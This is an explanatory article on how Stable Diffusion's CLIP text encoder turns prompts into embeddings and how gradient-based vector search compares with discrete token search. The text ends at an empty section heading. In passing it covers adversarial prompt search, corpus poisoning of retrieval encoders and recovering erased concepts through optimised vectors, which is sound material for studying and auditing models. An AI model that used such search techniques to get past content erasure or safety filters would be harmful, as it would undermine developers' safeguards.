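# CLIP text embeddings in Stable Diffusion: searching continuous vectors and searching words

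## How a prompt becomes the input that steers Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models that generate a picture from a user's written description, called the prompt. The first versions were released in 2022 with weights that anyone could download, and much of what researchers know about how text steers an image comes from experiments on them.

The text encoder of a model named CLIP converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) called embeddings. A separate network then draws the picture, and these embeddings are all it receives from the user.

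There are two ways to search for an input that produces a wanted picture. Vector search uses gradient descent to adjust the numbers that a prompt is converted into. It computes which direction each number should move to improve the result, moves it a little, and repeats. Token search changes the prompt, one word or piece of a word at a time, so every candidate is made of entries from CLIP's vocabulary. Vector search has far more options because the numbers can take values that no prompt produces, and the two searches can return quite different results for the same goal. People use them to teach a model a new object from a few photographs, to find a prompt that fits a picture, and to test whether a developer who removed some content from a model really removed it. Interpreting any of those results requires knowing where in the pipeline words are converted into numbers.

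### From five words to 77 vectors

*STEDiff* (2026), a paper on making images follow their prompts more closely, shows the prompt "a man riding a bicycle" token by token. CLIP's tokenizer converts the text to lower case and splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Byte pair encoding builds this vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, so common words become single tokens and rare words are split into several. The five words in this prompt become five tokens.

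The vocabulary has 49,408 entries, two of which are special symbols: a start token that opens every prompt and an end-of-text token that closes it. (The original CLIP paper, by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gives slightly different numbers, a vocabulary of 49,152 and a maximum length of 76. The released model has 49,408 and 77.)

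The encoder always works on 77 positions. In the bicycle example, the start token takes position 1, the five words take positions 2 to 6, and the end-of-text token takes position 7. Stable Diffusion 1.x fills the remaining 70 positions with copies of the end-of-text token, so 71 of the 77 positions hold that token. Short prompts are therefore mostly padding. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, write the general layout as $n + d + 2 = 77$, with $n$ prompt tokens, $d$ padding tokens and the two special tokens. A prompt can therefore hold at most 75 tokens, and the software cuts off anything beyond that.

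The text encoder then looks up each token in the embedding table, a matrix with one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, about 38 million numbers in all. The token's row is its token vector, so both occurrences of "a" get the same vector. The input is discrete until this lookup, since each position holds a single vocabulary entry and can't hold a blend of several. Every later step is arithmetic on real numbers, and one can compute a gradient through all of them.

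The encoder adds to each token vector a second learned vector that depends only on the position, and passes the 77 sums through a transformer with 12 layers. In each layer, an operation named self-attention lets positions exchange information. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each by a matrix multiplication, and then forms for position $i$ the weighted average

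$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}.$$

Each layer does this 12 times in parallel on slices of $d_h = 64$ numbers, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Radford and colleagues kept the mask so that they could start from a pretrained language model or add a language-modelling task, but they left both ideas for future work.

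That mask makes the output at position 1 the same for every prompt, because nothing comes before the start token. The output for the first "a" depends on no other word of the prompt, while the output for the second "a" also depends on "man" and "riding", so the two outputs differ even though their token vectors are identical. The output for "bicycle" can draw on all five words, and so can the output for each of the 70 padding tokens. Most text transformers add a padding mask, which keeps information about the text out of the padding positions, but CLIP's text encoder has none, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out.

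The encoder outputs a matrix of 77 rows and 768 columns, or 59,136 numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the whole matrix, although CLIP itself uses only one row.

### What CLIP's training rewarded

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford and colleagues, at OpenAI, built it to recognise pictures. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks side by side, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each training step took a batch of $N$ image–text pairs, computed one vector per image and one per text, and compared every image with every text. The measure of comparison was the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$ multiplied by a learned scale factor. The loss is then

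$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first logarithm is close to zero when image $i$ is much more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. The second is close to zero when text $i$ is much more similar to its own image than to the other images. Each batch held 32,768 matched pairs, so each training step had more than a billion mismatched pairs to push apart.

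The scale factor started at about 14 ($1/0.07$), and the developers capped it at 100. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with a single rival. The formula gives the right caption a probability of about 81 per cent at the starting scale and 99.995 per cent at a scale of 100. Small differences in CLIP similarity can therefore correspond to near certainty, which matters because many later experiments use this similarity as a score.

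OpenAI had first tried training a network to predict the exact words of the caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted which words occur, ignoring their order. Replacing prediction with the contrastive task made that baseline another four times more efficient. But the contrastive loss doesn't require the encoder to preserve a caption's wording. The encoder only has to preserve enough to distinguish the caption from the others in the batch, and for most captions a rough summary of the contents would do.

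CLIP's training loss uses the text encoder's top-layer output at only one position, the end-of-text token (position 7 in the example). CLIP normalises this output and multiplies it by a matrix that maps it into a space shared with the images. The result is the pooled embedding, which training matched with pictures. The top-layer outputs at the other 76 positions do not enter the loss. The word positions still affect the loss through the lower layers, where the end-of-text token draws on them. The padding positions have no effect on it, because the causal mask stops them from influencing anything earlier. This is presumably why CLIP could do without a padding mask.

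CLIP's training explicitly optimised only one vector, but Stable Diffusion conditions on all 77, which Kim and No call a fundamental misalignment. They are right about the loss, but the other vectors aren't necessarily empty or arbitrary. The same weights compute every position, and the drawing network later went through its own long training, during which it could learn to use whatever was useful in each vector.

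### From noise to a picture

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design Stable Diffusion is based on in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes random noise into a picture and has a network predict that noise from the mixture. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats.

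Earlier models ran the diffusion process on pixels, which takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a smaller array (the latent) and expand it again, and ran the diffusion process on the latents. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that developed the model, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps 4 numbers per location. This reduces a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, 48 times fewer. In the paper's comparison on ImageNet, with the same computing budget and two million training steps, a model with this factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than a pixel-based one. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

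Let $z_0$ be the latent of a training image, $\epsilon$ an array of random Gaussian noise, and $t$ a time step that sets how strong the noise is. The noisy latent is

$$z_t=\alpha_t z_0+\sigma_t\,\epsilon,\qquad \alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1,$$

with $\sigma_t$ near 0 for a nearly clean latent and near 1 for almost pure noise. The drawing network $\epsilon_\theta$ is a U-Net, a network that processes the latent at several resolutions, and it learns by minimising

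$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right],$$

the squared error between the true noise and the predicted noise, averaged over images with their captions, noise samples and time steps. Here $c$ is the encoder output for the image's caption.

The U-Net learns to use $c$ because the caption helps it predict the noise added to a latent. A very noisy latent is compatible with many pictures. If the caption mentions a bicycle, fewer pictures fit, which narrows down the noise that the network should predict. The loss never compares a finished picture with a prompt, so the text steers the image only because it helped to lower the prediction error during training.

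Stable Diffusion differs from the 2021 paper in its text encoder, which affects both searches. For text-to-image generation, Rombach and colleagues used the tokenizer from BERT, a Google language model, and trained the text encoder from scratch together with the U-Net, both on the loss above. The developers of Stable Diffusion instead took CLIP's already trained text encoder and froze it, an idea that CompVis credits to the paper on Imagen, another text-to-image model. The U-Net therefore learned to work with the vectors CLIP already produced.

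The loss is also a smooth function of $c$, so a researcher can hold the weights $\theta$ fixed and use the gradient to adjust $c$ or a token vector from which $c$ is computed. During training, the developers kept $c$ fixed and adjusted $\theta$.

### Where the text enters the U-Net

The encoder output reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. The operation resembles the self-attention inside CLIP, except that the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, slightly rearranged,

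$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=\varphi(z_t)\,W_Q,\qquad K=c\,W_K,\qquad V=c\,W_V.$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's intermediate description of the noisy image, with one row for each location, and the three matrices $W$ are learned. (Readers who check the original should know that the printed sizes of $W_Q$ and $W_V$ seem to have changed places.)

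At full resolution, the latent has 64 × 64 = 4,096 locations, so $QK^T$ is a table of 4,096 rows and 77 columns, with a score for each pair of image location and text position. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query vector, keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The softmax turns each row into 77 positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by $V$ gives each location a weighted average of the 77 value vectors, which the U-Net adds to its description of that location.

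Suppose that at one location in the image the scaled score is 3 for "man" and 1 for "bicycle", and that all other scores are low enough to ignore. The weights are then $e^3/(e^3+e^1)\approx 0.88$ for "man" and $0.12$ for "bicycle", and the location receives a blend of the two words' values in those proportions. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a review of image generators, describes the weights as a soft alignment between the parts of the image and the parts of the text.

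The keys determine where a text vector has influence, and the values determine what it contributes there. Both are linear functions of the same 768 numbers, so optimising a row of $c$ changes both.

The formula's output does not depend on the order of the 77 rows of $c$, because shuffling them reorders the keys and values together and leaves the weighted average unchanged. Any information about word order must therefore already be in the rows, where CLIP's position vectors and causal mask put it. Similar rows also add up in the softmax, so 70 nearly identical padding rows count 70 times. This is one reason to expect padding to affect the picture.

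The formula is defined for any matrix of the right shape, so the U-Net processes a matrix the same way whether or not any prompt could produce it. The same $c$ enters every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, so a matrix from an optimiser has as much control over the image as one from the text encoder.

### Guidance and the empty prompt

A model that generates with the plain conditional prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ tends to follow its prompt loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly replace the condition with a null token $\varnothing$, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a condition. When generating, they run the network both ways at each step and combine the two predictions:

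$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing).$$

Practitioners mostly use an equivalent form with a guidance scale $s = 1+w$. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives it as

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr),$$

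with an empty caption in the role of $\varnothing$.

Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one number in the noise with the empty prompt and 0.24 with "a man riding a bicycle", a difference of 0.04. With $s = 7.5$, the value in CompVis' sample code, the guided prediction is $0.20 + 7.5 \times 0.04 = 0.50$. The first formula, with $w = 6.5$, gives the same result, $7.5 \times 0.24 - 6.5 \times 0.20 = 0.50$. With $s = 1$ the result is the ordinary conditional prediction, 0.24, and with $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect and the result is 0.20. Guidance at $s = 7.5$ thus moves the prediction well past both of the network's own predictions, in the same direction as the prompt did. *Generative Models* (2026) likewise describes scales above 1 as an active shift away from the unguided prediction.

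The two conventions cause confusion, since $w = 0$ means ordinary conditional generation and $s = 0$ means that the model ignores the prompt.

Ho and Salimans motivate the formula with Bayes' rule. If both predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of $\log p(c \mid z_t)$, the log-probability that a classifier would assign to the condition given the noisy image, and guidance would favour images for which this probability is high. They add that the predictions of a real network need not correspond to any classifier. The case for guidance is therefore mostly empirical, but strong. On MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, Rombach and colleagues lowered the FID of their text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63 with a guidance scale of only 1.5. However, stronger guidance makes the images generated for one prompt more alike.

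Stable Diffusion encodes the empty prompt like any other. In version 1.x, the empty prompt consists of the start token and 76 end-of-text tokens, which CLIP turns into a 77 × 768 matrix that is far from all zeros. CompVis reports dropping the text in 10 per cent of cases when training versions 1.3 and 1.4. For 1.4, that stage ran for 225,000 steps with 2,048 images each, so the U-Net was shown about 46 million images with the empty prompt, far more than it can have been shown with any ordinary caption.

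Guidance multiplies the effect of a change in the embedding $c$ by the guidance scale. At a scale of 7.5, a change that moves the conditional prediction by 0.01 moves the guided prediction at that step by 0.075. The noise-prediction loss doesn't include this factor because it is computed from the conditional prediction alone. A vector optimised on that loss and then used at a scale of 7.5 is therefore used under conditions it wasn't optimised for. Results from papers that use different scales are also not directly comparable.

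### The encoders of versions 1.x and 2.1

Most of the research uses version 1.4 or a close relative, and some uses 2.1, which has a different text encoder. Version 1.x takes its text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. That name describes the image encoder OpenAI trained alongside it, a large Vision Transformer that divides pictures into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Version 2.1 uses OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, according to the model card from Stability AI, the company that released version 2. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*, a post by the non-profit LAION, describes how the developers trained this larger model on a public set of image–text pairs.

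| | Version 1.x | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Width of each vector | 768 | 1,024 |
| Size of the encoder output | 77 × 768 | 77 × 1,024 |
| Layer that feeds the U-Net | last | last but one |
| Padding | end-of-text token | a different token, according to Kim and No |

On the repository page for version 2, Stability AI specifies the encoder's "penultimate text embeddings", which come from the second-to-last layer. The released files fit that description. In a Hugging Face thread titled *different number of layers in the openclip text encoder*, a user counted 23 layers in 2.1 and 24 in LAION's original.

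The change alters how CLIP's training shaped the vectors that the U-Net receives. Version 1.x uses the last layer, where the contrastive loss did not depend on the outputs at the word positions. Version 2.1 uses the layer before it, where the loss did depend on those outputs, because the final layer still passes information from them to the end-of-text token. The U-Net of 2.1 therefore receives word vectors that training directly pushed to be useful. In both versions, the loss did not depend on the outputs at the padding positions.

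The evidence on padding is weaker. Kim and No report that Stable Diffusion 2.1 no longer fills unused positions with the end-of-text token. They say they know of no documentation explaining the change, and they believe it is incidental. However, at least one copy of the 2.1 tokenizer lists the end-of-text token as its padding token. Printing the token IDs before repeating an experiment on 2.1 would show which padding that copy uses.

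These differences make prompts easier to reuse across models than optimised vectors. A prompt that works on version 1.4 is a string of text, so one can also try it on 2.1. A vector optimised on 1.4 has 768 numbers, but 2.1 requires 1,024, so the vector cannot be used there. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) presents a later, larger model that differs further by adding a second text encoder.

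## What the mathematics says about searching vectors and searching tokens

Optimising an input to Stable Diffusion requires a loss $L$, a number that gets smaller as the result gets closer to the goal. It might be the noise-prediction error on a few photographs, or the negative of the CLIP similarity between a prompt and a picture. Vector search and token search can minimise the same loss, but they differ in the set of inputs they may try. We can learn a lot by comparing those sets, even without running an experiment.

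### Where an optimiser can act

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, write a prompt as a matrix $X$ with one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is "one-hot", with a 1 in the column of the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. If $E$ is the embedding table, the product $XE$ is the list of token vectors that enters the text encoder, and token search is the problem

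$$\min_{X}\;L(XE)\quad\text{subject to}\quad X_{iv}\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_v X_{iv}=1\ \text{ for every position } i.$$

Vector search relaxes this problem at some point between the prompt and the U-Net. The sizes below are for Stable Diffusion 1.x with all 75 free positions in use.

| What the optimiser adjusts | How many numbers | Something it can reach and text cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed token choices | 3,705,600 | a position that is 70 per cent "cat" and 30 per cent "dog" |
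| Token vectors | 57,600 | a vector ten times as long as any in the embedding table |
| Encoder output | 59,136 | the average of the outputs for two prompts |
| Pooled embedding | 768 | the exact vector that CLIP computes for a photograph |

Relaxed token choices keep the matrix $X$ but allow any non-negative weights that add up to one in each row. The encoder then receives weighted averages of token vectors. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) treats this as much the same as searching over vectors, since every set of weights corresponds to a vector. The search is slightly smaller, because an average cannot lie outside the region that the token vectors enclose. Many different mixtures also give the same vector, because 49,408 weights describe a point in only 768 dimensions.

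An optimiser that works on token vectors directly has no such boundary. It can also optimise the vectors at some positions and keep real tokens at the others, which *Distribution Prompting* (2025) calls hybrid tuning. Textual inversion does this with one free vector in an otherwise ordinary prompt. In all these cases the text encoder still processes the input, so the U-Net is always conditioned on an output of the encoder.

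Optimising the encoder output removes that last restriction. The U-Net in version 1.x does not take the pooled embedding as input, so even a perfect pooled embedding produces no picture until someone finds a matching prompt or encoder output. Researchers mostly use the pooled embedding to compute a loss, as Williams and colleagues do when they score a prompt by its CLIP similarity to a target image.

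### Counting the prompts

Each of the 75 free positions can hold any of 49,408 tokens, which gives $49{,}408^{75}\approx 10^{352}$ possible fillings. This count includes shorter prompts, since version 1.x pads them with a token from the same vocabulary. The number of distinct texts is somewhat lower, because different token sequences can spell the same text. For example, a search can fill three positions with the single-letter tokens for m, a and n, but typing "man" produces one token.

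No computer can try every possible prompt, or even every five-token suffix. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, put the number of such suffixes at about $10^{24}$. For CLIP's vocabulary, the number is closer to $2.9\times10^{23}$, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than nine billion years.

But $10^{352}$ points are very few for a space with 59,136 dimensions. A finite set of points has no volume, so a matrix drawn at random from any continuous distribution has probability zero of being the output for some prompt. The prompts are also too few for their outputs to come near most of the space. Splitting the range of each of the 59,136 numbers into a lower and an upper half makes $2^{59{,}136}\approx 10^{17{,}800}$ cells, and almost all of them contain no prompt's output.

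### Outputs that the encoder never produces

The encoder cannot produce every point in its output space, even when an optimiser puts arbitrary vectors into the 75 free positions. The causal mask makes the first row the same for every prompt and every choice of vectors, which fixes 768 of the output's 59,136 numbers.

Later rows have more freedom, though not much at first. Row 2 depends on one free token, so it can take at most 49,408 values, and row 3 can take at most about 2.4 billion. The rows must also be consistent with one another. Suppose we take the output for "a man riding a bicycle" and replace only the row for "man" with the row for "dog" from "a dog riding a bicycle". The rows for "riding" and "bicycle" and all the padding rows still carry information from "man". A prompt with "dog" in that position would have changed those rows too, so we should not expect any prompt to produce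 this spliced matrix.

The last step of the encoder adds another restriction. It is a layer normalisation, which takes the 768 numbers $x_k$ at each position, subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$:

$$y_k=\gamma_k u_k+\beta_k,\qquad u_k=\frac{x_k-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For any input at all,

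$$\sum_k u_k=0,\qquad \sum_k u_k^2=768\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}\approx 768.$$

So $u$ always lies in a flat slice of the space, at a distance of almost exactly $\sqrt{768}\approx 27.7$ from the origin. The scale and shift turn this thin spherical shell into a thin ellipsoidal one. The average of two outputs lies off the shell, because the midpoint between two points on a sphere is inside the sphere. If the $u$ vectors of two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.5 at some position, their average has length 24.0, and no input to the encoder produces a $u$ of that length.

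The encoder is a smooth function of 57,600 numbers, and its output space has 59,136 dimensions. Its outputs cannot fill that space, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square, so nearly all matrices in the space are outside the encoder's range. An optimiser that adjusts the encoder output freely will therefore usually leave that range at its first step. The U-Net accepts the resulting matrix but was not trained on any like it, so only experiments can show what image it produces.

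The encoder can also give the same output for different input vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that normalisation, attention and the small feed-forward networks are not one-to-one on arbitrary real numbers, although language models are invertible in practice on the token inputs they receive. For example, doubling all the inputs to layer normalisation leaves its output almost unchanged. Two searches can therefore end at quite different token vectors that have the same effect, and comparing their numbers would not reveal this.

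How much follows from the fact that no prompt produces a certain state? Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They prove that the steered activations almost surely match those of no prompt. This holds for a random steering vector and for the usual kind, the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. One can choose a steering vector to force a match at one position, but the two sequences then almost surely part at the next. ("Almost surely" means with probability one over the random draw of the model's initial weights. The proof also assumes smooth activation functions.)

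The theorems concern exact equality and leave near-matches open. Mishra and colleagues also claim that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, but this does not follow from the theorems, because different internal states can lead to the same output. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a suffix of ordinary tokens almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a steering vector that makes a language model answer in German. Similarly, even if no prompt gives a particular encoder output, some prompt may still give a picture that looks identical to the one made from that output.

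### Why the best vector is never worse than the best prompt

Every prompt has token vectors, and those vectors are among the candidates of a vector search. Let $X^*$ be the prompt with the lowest loss of all. A vector search over the same positions can always choose $X^*E$ and get exactly the same loss, so its best result is at least as good. The argument repeats at each stage, because every one-hot row is also a set of weights, every mixture is a vector, and every set of token vectors has an encoder output. If the loss depends on the input only through the encoder output, then

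$$\inf_{\text{encoder outputs}} L\;\le\;\inf_{\text{token vectors}} L\;\le\;\inf_{\text{relaxed choices}} L\;\le\;\min_{\text{tokens}} L.$$

Here $\inf$ is the greatest lower bound, which a search over real numbers may approach without reaching. In optimisation theory, the looser problems are relaxations of the stricter one, and this chain is the relaxation bound. The bound holds only when the searches use the same loss and the same number of positions.

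The bound also does not apply to performance on new cases. Khashabi and colleagues trained prompt vectors for GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, on five text classification tasks. They trained some vectors freely and kept others close to a given text. The free vectors usually did better, for example 87.5 against 84.7 per cent on the TREC task when the texts were instructions for other tasks. But on the news-classification task AGNews, the vectors kept near random sentences scored 88.2 per cent and the free ones 88.1. This does not contradict the bound, which compares the lowest possible values of the loss, because these scores are accuracies on test questions after 2,000 training steps. Similarly, a vector with a very low loss on four photographs might still produce worse pictures from fresh noise than a plain prompt does.

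If a prompt works, its own token vectors work too, but a vector that works does not show that any prompt does, since the best prompt may have a much higher loss. In a test of concept erasure, if an optimised vector brings back an object that a developer removed, the network can still draw that object, but someone who can only type may have no prompt that produces it.

In principle, a vector search could show that no prompt can succeed, without trying any of the $10^{352}$ prompts. This would follow if the lowest possible loss over all vectors were too high for success. But gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that lowest loss, because it can stop at a local minimum, where no small change to the vectors reduces the loss.

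In a one-variable example, the loss is $L(x)=(x^2-1)^2+0.3(x+1)$ and there is a token at $x=-1$, where the loss is 0. Gradient descent that starts at $x=2$ and takes small steps converges near $x=0.96$, with a loss of about 0.59. The token's loss is lower, so the failure of gradient descent to get below 0.5 doesn't show that no token can. The relaxation bound still holds, because a vector near $x=-1.04$ has a slightly lower loss than the token, but the search didn't find that vector.

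Real prompt vectors have this problem too. Khashabi and colleagues describe their optimisation as highly non-convex, with many local minima, and note that different random starting points lead to different prompts. *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), an earlier paper on language models, says that gradient descent moves parameters only a short way from where they start, so randomly initialised prompt vectors easily get stuck. Repeated failure from many starting points is stronger evidence that no suitable vector exists, but it doesn't prove it.

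Some searches fail because no solution exists, though, and theory can sometimes establish this. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a network trained to predict the tosses of coins whose biases vary uniformly at random. Optimised vectors placed before the input improved its predictions on new tasks, but they could not make it an optimal predictor for a mixture of two particular coins. Establishing that limit required an analysis of what the network had learned to compute, because a failed search alone would not have been enough.

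### Turning a vector back into tokens

An obvious plan is to run a vector search first and then project the result onto the nearest tokens. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a token vector has only two numbers, the loss is

$$L(x,y)=100x^2+y^2,$$

and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Vector | Loss | Distance from the vector optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0) | 9 | 0.3 |
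| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (−0.6, 0) | 36 | 0.6 |

This loss has a single minimum, so gradient descent finds the vector optimum (0, 0) with loss 0. The token nearest to it is A, with a loss of 9, although B has a loss of only 1. Projection measures distance equally in all directions, but the loss is a hundred times more sensitive to $x$ than to $y$, so B has the lower loss even though it is farther away along $y$.

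Relaxing the choice of token to a weighted mixture doesn't avoid the difficulty. A mixture of two thirds A and one third C gives exactly (0, 0) and a loss of 0, although these are the two worst tokens in the vocabulary. Rounding the mixture to its heaviest token gives A again. One could instead treat the weights as probabilities and minimise the average loss of the tokens drawn. For this mixture the average is $\tfrac23\cdot 9+\tfrac13\cdot 36=18$, which correctly reflects how bad both tokens are, and the average is lowest when all the weight is on B. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) describes an existing method with this objective. The method has to approximate the random draws to obtain a gradient, and the approximation reintroduces mixtures.

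Projection also discards a lot of information. Every vector in a region around a token projects to that token, and Khashabi and colleagues prove that the region contains infinitely many vectors, except in degenerate cases. In the example, any move from A shorter than 0.45, half the distance to C, ends at a vector that projects back to A. Williams and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted random search to prompts. Small random moves around a token vector would often have projected back to the same token, so they drew random replacement tokens instead.

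Khashabi and colleagues tested how well vectors inside such a region can perform a task. They started each search at the vectors of a chosen text and added a penalty to the training loss for distance from that text. The 62 texts were unrelated to the five tasks. On four of the tasks, the trained vectors projected to the chosen text almost word for word, with an average overlap score of at least 94 per cent, and accuracy was lower by 2 per cent or less than with vectors trained without the penalty. On the fifth, TREC, the overlap was 86 per cent and the loss of accuracy 2.3 per cent. One prompt that classified news articles with 89.2 per cent accuracy projected to an instruction to write down the conclusion that follows from two facts. The effect was stronger in larger models. On a film-review task, accuracy fell by 1.2 per cent with the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2 per cent with the largest.

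In this work, vectors outside the embedding table steered GPT-2 very well but had no reliable connection to the words nearest to them. Williams and colleagues cite it as showing that such vectors have little meaning to the model, but I think the results point the other way. The experiments used a language model, so they do not show how unreliable the nearest words are in CLIP, but the geometry of projection is the same there. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) accordingly advises against optimising vectors freely and then relying on the nearest tokens. It instead uses the loss at real tokens to guide the vectors throughout the search.

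### Estimating the effect of a token swap

A search that stays with real tokens has to decide which one to replace, and with what. Trying every single replacement at 75 positions takes about 3.7 million evaluations of the loss for one step. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, a method for finding changes of single characters that mislead a text classifier, used a much cheaper estimate. Close to the current token vector $e_{\text{old}}$, the loss is nearly linear, so

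$$L(e_{\text{new}})-L(e_{\text{old}})\;\approx\;(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla L,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient at $e_{\text{old}}$. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network yield this gradient for all positions together. Multiplying it by the embedding table then gives an estimate for every possible swap, all 3.7 million of them in CLIP's case.

Shahgir and colleagues applied the estimate to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They flattened the encoder output into one vector and compared it by cosine similarity with the outputs for a target text and the original text. Their loss falls as the vector moves towards the target and away from the original. The gradient passes only through the text encoder, so a step doesn't require any images.

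In the three-token example, the gradient at A is $(200\times 0.3,\;0)=(60,\,0)$. The two possible swaps from A look like this:

| Swap | $e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}$ | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | (−0.3, 1) | −18 | −8 |
| A to C | (−0.9, 0) | −54 | +27 |

The estimated loss is lower for C, the worst token, than for B, the best. From A to C, the true loss falls to 0 a third of the way along, then rises back to 9 at two thirds and to 36 at C. The estimate is very accurate for a step of one per cent of the way to C, where the estimated change is −0.54 and the true change is −0.53. Vector search can take such a step, but token search can't, because there is no token there.

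The missing part is the curvature of the loss. For this loss the exact change is

$$\Delta L=d\cdot\nabla L+100\,d_x^2+d_y^2,\qquad d=e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}},$$

so the estimate is off by 81 for C and by 10 for B. Doubling the length of a jump doubles the linear term and quadruples the error. For a general smooth loss, curvature produces an error that grows in this way for small jumps, and for long ones higher-order terms can make it better or worse. Jones and colleagues put it briefly: "first-order approximations degrade with distance".

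The estimate often fails to rank the best swap first, but it is useful for making a shortlist. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the estimated and true rankings of swaps for text encoders used in document search. The estimate put the best swap first 9 per cent of the time and among the top ten 58 per cent of the time. A random guess from a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the size in one of their examples, would be right about 0.003 per cent of the time. I know of no comparable figures for CLIP.

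Most methods therefore use the gradient to choose several candidates and then compute the true loss for each. In the example, a shortlist of one contains only C, which is worse than A, so the search keeps A. A shortlist of two also contains B, the best token, so the search finds it.

Jones and colleagues also estimate the change by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens, which they found works better than using the gradient at the current token alone. Averaging over A, B and C gives $(-20,\,0.67)$, and the estimated change is then about +6.7 for B and +18 for C. Both estimates are positive, which favors staying at A. That is wrong for B, but B still ranks ahead of C, so even a shortlist of one replacement would include it.

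Another remedy is to exclude candidates whose predicted improvement is too large to trust. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes a search for pairs of tokens whose internal representations are similar to a chosen degree. In the models' earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss, which the researchers compared to taking steps that are too large. They limited how negative a candidate's gradient could be, rejected any swap that delivered less than 30 per cent of the predicted improvement, and tightened the limit after each rejection. With a limit of −20, this rule would exclude C in our example and accept B, because B's true improvement of 8 is 44 per cent of the predicted 18.

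A token search that computes the true loss for each swap accepts only swaps that lower it. The search can still stop at a prompt that no single swap improves, even when changing two tokens together would. Failing to find a working prompt therefore doesn't prove that none exists. The same is true of a vector search that fails to find a working vector.

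## Experiments that remove or replace parts of the encoder output

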